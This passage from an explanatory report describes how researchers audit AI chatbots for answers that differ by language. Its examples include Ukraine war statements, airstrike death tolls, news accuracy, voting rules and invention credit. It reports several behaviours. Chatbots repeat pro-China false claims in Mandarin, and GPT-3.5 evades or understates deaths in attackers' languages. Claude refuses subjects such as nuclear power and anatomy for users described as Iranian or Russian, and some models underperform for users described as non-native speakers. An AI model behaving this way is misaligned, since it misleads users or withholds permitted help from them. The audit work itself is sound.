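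Squaring makes moderate differences look small, so the auditor should also report *p* − *q*, which shows the direction of the difference. Putting proportions from only a few repeats into the formula also inflates the excess. If the true probability is 0.5 in both languages and the auditor uses five repeats in each, chance alone produces an average excess of 0.1. Counting disagreements directly avoids this. The auditor compares every answer in one language with every answer in the other, then compares every pair of separate repeats within each language, and subtracts the average within-language disagreement rate from the between-language rate. The result for a single question may be slightly negative, but over many questions it averages out at the true value.

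The method also works for questions with more than two possible answers, where the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in the probability of each answer.

Translating a question changes its phrasing as well as its language, so repeating the question in identical wording may still understate ordinary variation in the answers. Every model that Alali and colleagues tested changed its stance on at least one issue in response to rewording alone. A stricter control compares the difference between languages with the difference between two wordings in one language. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to the written reasoning that models give with their answers. In every comparison, the reasoning was more similar between two English versions of a question than between an English version and a translation, so rewording alone did not account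 for the difference.

### Scoring the answers

Whoever scores an open answer should not know which language it came from. One way to hide the language is to translate every answer into the same one and shuffle them, though translation can remove differences in tone. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) checked this method by having a model judge score answers both in the original language and in English translation. The scores agreed closely for most languages and somewhat less well for Zulu.

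Human raters can notice a telling omission, but they are slow and may have loyalties that affect their ratings. For an answer about Jasenovac, it would be sensible to use both Croatian and Serbian raters and report how often they agree. A model judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but people need to check its work in each language. Alali and colleagues had people check a random 60 of the 3,117 answers, and the judge was right on 58. Only about a sixth of the answers came from translated prompts, so the sample probably contained around ten of them, too few to reveal a problem with Turkish or Hindi.

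Raters can score each answer on a scale or compare two answers side by side, as in the *Nature* study of state media by Waight and colleagues (2026). In either case they should look at individual claims, because a program that measures the overall similarity of two texts can miss differences in substance. Sun and colleagues found that more than half of the answer pairs in the top quarter for overall similarity fell outside the top quarter when compared step by step. Bilingual readers' judgements matched the step-by-step comparison better than the overall one.

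### Reporting refusals separately

An assistant may decline to answer more often in one language than in another, and leaving out the refusals distorts the comparison. Mistral approved 17% of the Swiss proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. But *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* records refusals for 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers. The Romansh approval rate would have been about 48% if every refusal had been a no, and about 90% if every refusal had been a yes. Reporting both limits shows how much the result depends on the missing answers.

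Refusals also count as findings. Gemini refused 98% of the short German questions and 54% of the Romansh ones. These rates depend on how a refusal is defined. The study counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies as refusals, though a user might have found some of them helpful.

Dropping invalid answers makes a model look more consistent than it is, because only its valid answers are compared. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) proposes treating each invalid answer as a separate category that matches no other answer. This removes the bias but combines refusal and disagreement in one number. An audit of contested facts should report the refusal rate for each language first, then the excess divergence among the remaining answers.

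### The Political Compass in three languages

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, October 2026) followed much of this procedure and shows how far its results can be trusted. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements. The quiz scores the taker from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). The researchers used its official English, Spanish and French versions, submitted each statement separately and ran the quiz four times per language.

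All five models came out left of centre in every language, but their economic scores moved by very different amounts.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Mistral was the least left-wing of the five models in English and the most left-wing in Spanish, which alone reversed the order of four of the ten pairs of models. Across both axes, four or five of the ten pairs changed order between English and each of the other languages. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. GPT-4o and Mistral, for instance, were only 0.06 apart on the English social axis.

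Several shifts were much larger than the variation between repeats. Mistral's economic score fell by 1.72 points between English and Spanish, while the standard deviation of that shift over the four runs was 0.24. The researchers also redrew the list of statements at random thousands of times to check whether any result depended on a few of them. Thirteen of the 30 shifts remained distinguishable from zero in this test, and none of them were Qwen's.

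The researchers' further tests make it uncertain whether Mistral is more left-wing in Spanish. They first replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations, and twelve of the thirteen shifts persisted. The exception was Mistral's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank to 1.19 points and no longer passed the redrawing test, although three of the four reversals it had caused remained.

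They then reworded the quiz in all three languages by translating it into German and back. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish, which had appeared with the official wording, disappeared. Four of the five models now moved clearly to the left in Spanish, whereas only Mistral had done so with the official wording. A different political quiz also produced differences between languages, but the pattern across models was not the same.

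A score of −6.59 therefore describes how Mistral responded to one Spanish version of one quiz. The study is good evidence that such scores depend on language, but weak evidence that any model has a fixed political lean in a given language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a contrary result by Weeber and colleagues (2026), who tested six models on 239 statements from voting guides in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences.

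### How audits go wrong

**Translation can change the claim.** Alali and colleagues asked models which side was justified in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. In the paper's sample prompts, the Ukrainian version keeps the word "justified", but the Russian version drops it and asks roughly which side "acted" in the conflict. A model could therefore answer "Russia" without defending the invasion. The error seems not to have affected the results, since none of the seven models tested in translation changed its stance on the issue.

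Translation errors tend to produce a large difference on a few items, which disappears with a second translation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues looked for such errors before examining any responses and flagged ten of the 62 quiz statements for changes in meaning. Removing those ten did not change the direction of any Spanish–English shift that had passed the redrawing test.

**Model judges can score some languages higher than others.** Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had model judges rate the same answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish among the lowest. The usual check, whether a judge picks the better of two answers, misses this bias because a judge can rank answers correctly in every language and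 still give one language higher scores.

The way judges rank answers can also change with the language. Yin (2026) gave four judges the same pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts differed from the English verdicts. Yin did not repeat identical comparisons, so some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but every judge was also less accurate outside English.

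A judge with a language bias will favour the same language on every topic, including undisputed ones. Yin's study also tests for this bias directly by having each judge compare an English answer with a Chinese translation of the same answer, which should result in a tie. The four judges called a tie between 82.3% and 97.5% of the time, and otherwise picked the Chinese version more often than the English one.

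**Weak comprehension can look like neutrality.** A model that barely understands a question may give a middling score or a vague reply, which an auditor could mistake for balance. In Chupilkin's audit, the lean towards Ukraine was weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online, and poor comprehension could explain this. Weak comprehension can also look like caution. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes a check of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers in which small models had avoided giving harmful help. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model had objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

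The signs are scores that drift towards the middle on every topic in low-resource languages, wrong answers to the undisputed questions, and agreement with both a statement and its opposite. For questions with a known answer, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) recommends classifying each pair of answers as both right, one right or both wrong before comparing consistency. Otherwise a model may look more consistent only because it answers more questions correctly.

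**The models are out of date.** A sound audit can still describe a product that nobody uses any more. Between English and French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.8 points to the right on the economic axis, while its successors GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 moved 0.9 and 1.7 points to the left, so the GPT-3.5 result would have been a wrong guide to the direction of both later models. People can detect such changes only by repeating the test, so auditors should publish their exact prompts and scoring rules and rerun the test whenever the model changes.

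## Testing questions that have one right answer

Questions with answers that anyone can check, such as the date of an election or the death toll of a flood, are the easiest to audit because a researcher can mark each answer right or wrong without judging its slant. Assistants usually make more mistakes in some languages than in others. This is unfair to people who speak the languages with more mistakes, but it doesn't always give them a different set of facts.

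### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose 1,000 speakers of one language each ask an assistant the same 100 questions, and 80% of its answers are right.

If the errors are scattered, each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten values. Out of 1,000 people, about 800 get the right answer to any given question, and about 20 get each of the wrong ones. Everyone ends up wrong about something, but so few people share each mistake that anyone who asks a few friends will probably notice it.

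If the errors are shared, the assistant gives everyone the right answer to 80 of the questions and the same wrong answer to the other 20. Accuracy is still 80%, but the community now shares 20 false beliefs, so asking friends only confirms them.

An auditor can tell these cases apart by estimating the chance that two people who ask the same question get the same false answer. That chance is 10 × 0.02² = 0.004, or 0.4%, if the errors are scattered and 20% if they are shared.

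If an assistant makes the same mistake in two languages, it misinforms both communities but doesn't give them different facts. When both answers are wrong, the auditor should therefore also record whether they match, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* does.

### The gaps in older models

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) measured how well models' answers matched across languages, separately from how often they were right. Consistency was low on average, and larger models were not visibly more consistent. Consistency was highest between languages that share a lot of vocabulary, which suggests that the models tied facts to particular words. When the researchers edited a new fact into a model in one language, the fact was more likely to carry over to languages in which the model's answers already matched its answers in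 the first.

The quality of health answers also varied widely by language. Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* reported in 2024 that researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had asked GPT-3.5 more than 2,000 health questions. About 10% of the answers were unacceptable in English, 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and 45% in Hindi. GPT-3.5 graded the answers itself, and people checked only some of the grades. "Unacceptable" also covered incomplete or inappropriate answers, so the figures don't show how often the answers were false.

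Newer models have not entirely closed the gap when they answer from training alone. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models on the same questions in six languages. The larger models answered more questions correctly, but several still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* found similar inconsistency across languages in four recent models that anyone can download, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.

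### Same-day news in six languages

Most people use assistants that can search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these on the day's news for two weeks in February 2026. Each day, the researchers collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services, whose local journalists write in their own language instead of translating an English feed. A model then turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions a day, each with five options, about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. The six chatbots answered 2,100 questions each, giving 12,600 answers in total. The table shows the percentage each chatbot got right.

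| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
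| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

Hindi was every chatbot's worst language. The other four languages averaged within 2.4 points of English, and the two best chatbots did slightly better in Arabic and Russian than in English. Excluding GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI. The average Hindi gap of 12 points is much smaller than GPT-3.5's 35-point gap on health, although the two tests are too different for a strict comparison.

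The questions were not translations of one another, so some of the Hindi gap comes from differences in the news stories. BBC Hindi ran more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots were less accurate on these topics in every language. Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared education stories alone. They also sent every request from servers in the United States, which may have steered Hindi searches towards English pages. The answer options made the questions easier. In a one-day trial without them, accuracy across all languages fell by 16 to 17 points.

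Most of the errors came from the search. Three model judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, though all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. In 38.8%, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the right topic but with different details. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Turning search off cut accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 points.

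One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but English maritime reports give 10% to 12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%. The researchers marked this wrong because it didn't match the article, though it may not be clear which figure is right. Other mistakes are harder to defend. An Arabic question asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the flooded Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. BBC Arabic gave about 180,000, but GPT-5 found reports of 50,000. Since 50,000 was not among the options, it chose 10,000.

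Suzgun and colleagues noticed similar wrong substitutions in chatbots from all four companies they tested, which suggests that the chatbots share errors. The multiple-choice format somewhat exaggerates the similarity, because two chatbots guessing at random among four wrong options would agree a quarter of the time.

Even a shared error may not give Hindi speakers a different account from the one English speakers get. The "wrong" figure for mariners was the one in English reports, so a Hindi speaker who asked GPT-5 would agree with English readers and disagree with a neighbour who had read BBC Hindi. That is closer to homogenisation than to fragmentation. The citations fit this pattern, since for Hindi questions the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, including every Hindi news outlet, though it made up only 3.1% of the citations.

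### Voting rules in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it used matched questions. The researchers, working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group, asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states in June 2026. Each state had 15 ordinary voter questions and five built on false or misleading claims. Asking all 20 in both languages produced 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, researchers first compiled full answers from official sources, and seven analysts then coded the chatbots' answers against them.

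The chatbots answered 71% of the ordinary questions accurately and completely in English and 55% in Spanish. All six did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. About two-thirds of the overall decline came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%.

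These omissions can cause someone to lose their vote, but they don't create a conflicting account of the rules, just as an article missing from one Wikipedia edition doesn't contradict the edition that has it.

The researchers asked each question only once. That isn't enough to measure reliably how often individual answers disagree, but random variation is as likely to improve the Spanish results as the English ones, so it mostly cancels out over 900 answers per language. The error rates are probably higher than they would be in a national sample, because the institute picked several states for their recent rule changes.

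Some mistakes appeared in both languages. In Arizona, voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. Seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate, and only six of the 12 were in Spanish, so the errors weren't confined to Spanish. On a Pennsylvania question, all six models, in at least one language, missed a 2025 court ruling that a wrong or missing date on the envelope can't by itself invalidate a mail ballot.

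### False claims in the news

A false claim that a government or its supporters promote is different, because everyone who accepts it believes much the same story. If an assistant repeats such claims more often in one language, it could give speakers of that language the same false beliefs.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has tested for this repeatedly. NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025), published on 7 February 2025, reports how often ten chatbots failed in seven languages:

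| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) reports a higher failure rate in English than in French or Italian, so the chatbots did not do worse in every language other than English. The rates overstate how often the chatbots repeated falsehoods, because they also count non-responses as failures.

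NewsGuard bases its prompts on its own database of false claims in the news. For each claim, it writes a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by someone trying to spread it. Ten claims make 30 prompts per chatbot, and the 2025 percentages are consistent with 300 answers per language. If NewsGuard used the same mix in 2025, about a third of those answers show whether a chatbot will help spread a false claim rather than what it tells a curious reader. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in finding failures.

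A newer NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims and reports the results for ordinary questions (neutral and leading) separately. On these questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's assistant rejected it in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing Xinhua, China's state news agency. DeepSeek repeated it, citing a Russian state site, and so did Microsoft's Copilot, citing a site that French investigators have linked to Chinese state media. A reader who checked one chatbot against another could have become more confident in the false claim.

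This is the best evidence here that assistants share errors that differ by language, but the difference is modest. Mandarin had about 20 more false answers out of 220, all from ten claims. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Two-thirds of the Mandarin answers did not repeat the false claim, so many Mandarin speakers would have received a correction.

The audit also doesn't show whether Mandarin speakers would be better off with a search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison in English, using 15 Chinese, Russian and Iranian false narratives that NewsGuard supplied. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them and failed less often than the first page of search results. Google objected that such questions are rare. That is a fair criticism of NewsGuard's tests in general, since they measure how chatbots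 respond when someone asks about propaganda but not how often people ask.

### Asking in English instead

People who get poor answers in their own language can try English, but the assistant may then treat them differently. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short user biographies before 1,817 English questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. On the misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On the science questions, Claude and Llama showed a similar but less certain drop.

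Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the question came with no biography. For users from Iran and Russia, the subjects it refused to answer questions on included nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks. Refusing a whole group's questions on a subject could leave all of them missing the same facts, even though a refusal contains no false information.

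Real users seldom introduce themselves with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the invented biographies were caricatures. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. The result is a reason for concern about assistants that remember personal details, but it can't be used to estimate how today's assistants treat someone whose English is weak.

### Which facts now match

In 2026 the leading assistants were about equally reliable in most major languages on subjects that many outlets had covered. For example, the chatbots refuted 91% of the false election claims in English and endorsed 4 of 300. In Spanish they refuted 89% and endorsed 7 of 300. They did best on old fraud allegations that journalists had checked in detail.

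Answers about recent news differ more between languages when the news is local. The Hindi failures often involved village-level incidents or remarks by people the English-language press rarely covers. Answers about local procedures differ mainly in how much the assistant leaves out. When asked whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the chatbots gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

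None of these audits of commercial chatbots covered a language with very little text online. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and still came last, so a language with far fewer pages to search would probably do worse. Speakers of such a language may also have to rely on smaller models. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in eight languages and found that the smallest had the widest gaps between English and the other languages.

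## Testing disputed events and national claims

When two sides dispute who is to blame for a war or who invented a machine, an auditor often has no agreed answer to check against. The auditor can still compare an assistant's answers across languages to see whether speakers of each language get their own side's account. Researchers have found this pattern in answers about wars, border disputes and inventions. The size of the difference varies widely, and in languages with little text online, some of it may arise because the assistant understands the language poorly.

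### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin's September 2026 test of statements about the war in Ukraine is the widest-ranging of these audits. It covers ten topics, including responsibility for the war, Western sanctions and the claims to Crimea. Each topic has one statement that favours Russia and one that favours Ukraine. On NATO, for example, one statement defends Russia's use of force to keep Ukraine out of the alliance, and the other defends Ukraine's wish to join it for protection. The three models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave 67,200 scores in all.

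Chupilkin turned these into one number per language:

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

If the models' agreement averages 20 out of 100 for the pro-Russian statements and 80 for the pro-Ukrainian ones, the balance is −60. A balance of 0 means the models agreed equally with both sets.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
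| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin | −42.72 |
| Sango | −27.31 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with Ukrainian and Sango at the two extremes. Each figure averages 600 scores, and random variation between repeats is unlikely to explain the 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian. A cruder test could miss that gap, which may be why the models Alali and colleagues tested never switched sides on this war.

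Chupilkin then gave each of 197 countries the average balance of its official languages. The mean was −47.92 and the standard deviation 4.72, so a typical country was within about 5 points of the mean on a 200-point scale. The study's world map colours countries by their distance from that mean, so a country can appear in red, which marks it as Russia-leaning, even though the models' answers in its languages firmly favoured Ukraine.

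These small differences between countries line up with real political ones:

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation with balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support six UN resolutions on the war, 2022–23 | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the donor's GDP | 41 | −0.707 |

For the UN votes, Chupilkin counted a vote in favour as 0, an abstention as 0.5 and a vote against as 1. Where the models' answers were less favourable to Ukraine, the public tended to like Russia more, and the government tended to give Ukraine less aid and less support in UN votes. The UN correlation is the weakest of the three and accounts for only about 15% of the variation in votes.

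The pattern held for each of the three models and when any one topic was removed. Chupilkin's range for the first correlation, 0.44 to 0.62, allows for the choice of topics and for variation between repeats but treats the 35 countries as fixed. A conventional calculation that treats them as a sample gives a wider range of about 0.29 to 0.76.

None of the 20 statements is a fact that someone could look up. The closest are the pairs on Russia's motives and on whether Western weapons have prolonged the war, and both require interpretation. Some pairs don't conflict, since a person can believe that NATO's expansion and Russia's foreign policy both bear substantial responsibility for the war. A Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker could receive these different assessments and still agree on who crossed the border and when.

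### Politics or poor comprehension

A model that understands a language badly can produce the same pattern without any difference in its politics. Suppose that its balance is −50 in any language it understands, and that it gives both sides' statements the same middling score when it doesn't understand them. If it understands a share *c* of the statements, then

balance = *c* × (−50)

With *c* at 0.55 the balance is −27.5, almost exactly the figure for Sango.

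Models' poor comprehension of some languages could also produce much of the map. European languages generally have plenty of text for models to learn from, and European governments mostly voted against Russia at the UN and sent Ukraine aid. Many African and Asian languages have little text, and many governments in those regions abstained. The five countries that Chupilkin names at the Russia-leaning end each have an official language with relatively little text online: Sango in the Central African Republic, Bambara in Mali, Dhivehi in the Maldives, Tamazight in Algeria and Lao in Laos.

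The Central African Republic shows how much one such language can affect a country's balance. Its official languages are French and Sango, and its balance is −38.25. If that is a simple average of the two languages' scores, French scores about −49, close to the mean for all countries. Sango alone would then put the country at the end of the list, and someone there who asked in French would get a typical answer.

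Chupilkin's methods do not rule this out. Software translated the statements and checked the translations, but Chupilkin says these checks don't establish that the meaning is the same in every language. The study reports no test of whether the models understood the statements. One robustness check excludes countries that use English, French or Spanish, but models understand those languages better than most, so excluding them doesn't address the problem.

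However, comprehension can't fully explain the scores. Models have far more Russian and Mandarin text to learn from than Ukrainian, yet both languages scored closer to zero than Ukrainian did. After Ukraine, the countries with the most pro-Ukrainian scores were Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland, though Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian are small languages. If comprehension alone explained the scores, Russian should have produced one of the strongest leanings towards Ukraine and Latvian one of the weaker ones.

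The gap between Russian and Ukrainian is therefore good evidence that the models' judgements change with language. The scores for African languages are poor evidence of this, because the models may not understand those languages well. Adding undisputed statements, some true and some false, would help separate the two causes. If the models distinguished true statements from false ones as well in Sango as in Swedish, poor comprehension would no longer be a plausible explanation.

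The models' strong preference for Ukraine also limits how much language can change their answers. In disputes where their preference is weaker, a shift of the same size could change which side their answers favor, as when GPT-4o-mini favored Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. But rewording the question alone can also reverse a weak preference, as it did on Kashmir for eight of the nine models Alali and colleagues tested.

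### How many people an airstrike killed

The number of people killed in an airstrike is a fact, even if both sides have reasons to misreport it. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested whether the death toll GPT-3.5 gave depended on the language of the question. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of violent events. Each question gave the attacker, the date and the place, and asked how many people had died. They asked each question fifty times in the attacker's language and fifty times in the language of the people attacked.

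The reported death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of 11 and 12 points. At that rate, a strike with 12 deaths in the Arabic answer would have about 8 in the Hebrew one.

These averages leave out evasive answers, in which GPT-3.5 denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Such answers were far more common in the attacker's language (50 to 7 in Hebrew versus Arabic, and 52 to 0 in Turkish versus Kurdish). Counting them as reports of no deaths would raise the average difference to more than 50%. When asked in Turkish how many Kurds had died in a Turkish airstrike, GPT-3.5 often described 13 Turks killed in a cave, apparently captives whom the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed in 2021.

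Comparing the two conflicts helps test whether GPT-3.5 simply reported fewer deaths in languages with less text. Turkish has several times as many speakers as Kurdish, while Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic. If the amount of text explained the difference, the two results should have gone in opposite directions.

GPT-3.5's higher Arabic figures were less accurate than its Hebrew ones. Steinert and Kazenwadel searched a news archive for Arabic reports published within three days of each Israeli strike. The death tolls in these reports matched the database, which draws largely on international media. GPT-3.5's figures were significantly higher than the reported ones in both languages, apparently because it substituted tolls from more famous attacks or running totals for a whole campaign. The archive contained a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of 50 Turkish strikes, which may explain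 why GPT-3.5 so often did not answer the question in Turkish.

The descriptions also varied by language. When the researchers asked what happened in each Israeli strike, the Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often. The Arabic answers mentioned the United Nations 13 times, and the Hebrew answers never did. Kurdish answers mentioned dead children ten times as often as Turkish ones, but "terrorist" was only 8% more frequent in Turkish.

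A smaller test of GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, found the same tendencies. Both models are now several generations old, and an assistant that searches the web could look up the reports that GPT-3.5 confused, so the 34% figure is a poor guide to what assistants tell people today. Steinert and Kazenwadel also say that they may have chosen the conflicts where such an effect was most likely, because language clearly divides the two sides.

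### One document, two verdicts

A newer model can get the same facts right in two languages and still judge them differently. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a statement that dozens of Ukrainian civil society groups had published in May 2019. The statement warned the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, not to cross "red lines" such as holding separate talks with Russia or delaying membership of the EU and NATO. In separate Russian and Ukrainian conversations, Smirnov asked ChatGPT to translate the statement, explain its political meaning and describe its signatories.

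Both conversations gave the right date and noted that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote and that no trade unions or business associations had signed. But the Russian answers called the signatories a "quasi-elite" that exercised "ideological supervision" over an elected leader. The Ukrainian answers called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" that restrained power from below. Smirnov links the terms in the Russian answers to Russian state media and those in the Ukrainian answers to Western political science.

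The answers in the transcripts are more alike than these labels suggest. In both languages, ChatGPT said the signatories were telling Zelensky that winning an election gave him no mandate to change the country's course. The Ukrainian answer also called the list of red lines a map of forbidden actions. Both answers give the statement the same purpose and differ mainly on whether it was legitimate.

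Smirnov acknowledges that the study used only one conversation per language about one document, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast would appear again in a second Russian conversation. The three questions in each conversation aren't independent tests, because each answer influences the next. In Russian, the third question repeated follow-up topics that ChatGPT had just suggested. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*, a later version of the study found a contrast in the same direction in Claude Opus, though its strength varied between the models.

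Other tests also found Russian propaganda terms or claims in Russian answers. An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent reports that DeepSeek used Kremlin terminology in 29% of its Russian answers, such as "special military operation" for the 2022 invasion. Klynina's *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested models that anyone can download, including one adapted for Ukrainian users. When asked in Russian to analyze questions about government, this model could rate Russian propaganda claims as more likely true than false. Developers who adapt a model for one community can't assume that it will reflect that community's view of events in every language.

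### Who gets the credit

Credit for an invention is easier to measure than a verdict on a war because an auditor can check which names appear in the answer. Guey and colleagues did this for 75,896 answers about disputed inventions and discoveries. The largest shift among the claimants they highlight was for Alexander Popov, the Russian claimant to the radio. This table gives the percentage of answers that named some of the others.

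| Claimant | Dispute | Claimant's language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
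| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

The best-known claimants appeared in almost every answer in every language. Language mainly affected whether a less famous rival was also named. Guey and colleagues estimate that asking in a claimant's language raised the odds of naming that person by 80%, after controlling for answer length, question wording and the claimants' prominence. Someone who would otherwise appear in half the answers would then appear in about 64%.

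The researchers included a control, the invention of magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all associated with English. Language made little or no difference to the answers about it, which suggests that the effect comes from national rivalry rather than translation itself. Two language models recorded which names each answer contained and agreed 98.4% of the time, but no human checked their work.

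Only 4.6% of all answers presented one claimant as the sole inventor, but the rate depended on how the question was worded. It was 3.1% when the question named two rivals, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?", and 11.2% when it simply asked who invented something, as most people probably would. Users who have never heard of the rival most need the fuller answer, but they are less likely to get it because they can't name the rival in their question.

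Sole credit was most common when the famous claimant came from an English-speaking country, as with insulin, the liquid-fuel rocket and the aeroplane. People who ask only in English may therefore get the narrowest account.

### A war missing from the Persian answers

*Lost in Translation*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), compares English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The ADL, an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, ran the comparison in March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Researchers asked each assistant eight questions about the war and antisemitism, ten times in each language. The ADL reports 800 answers in total, although that design would produce 640.

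The clearest difference was whether the answers treated the war as already happening. Asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war with Iran, Gemini named the war in English and referred to American casualties. In Persian, it described what American involvement would probably look like if a conflict broke out. ADL also collected nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. ADL doesn't know why the Persian answers missed current events. The assistants may have searched the web less often when the question was in Persian, which would explain both the old information and the missing links. But some of the Persian answers that ADL quotes from Grok do mention the 2026 war.

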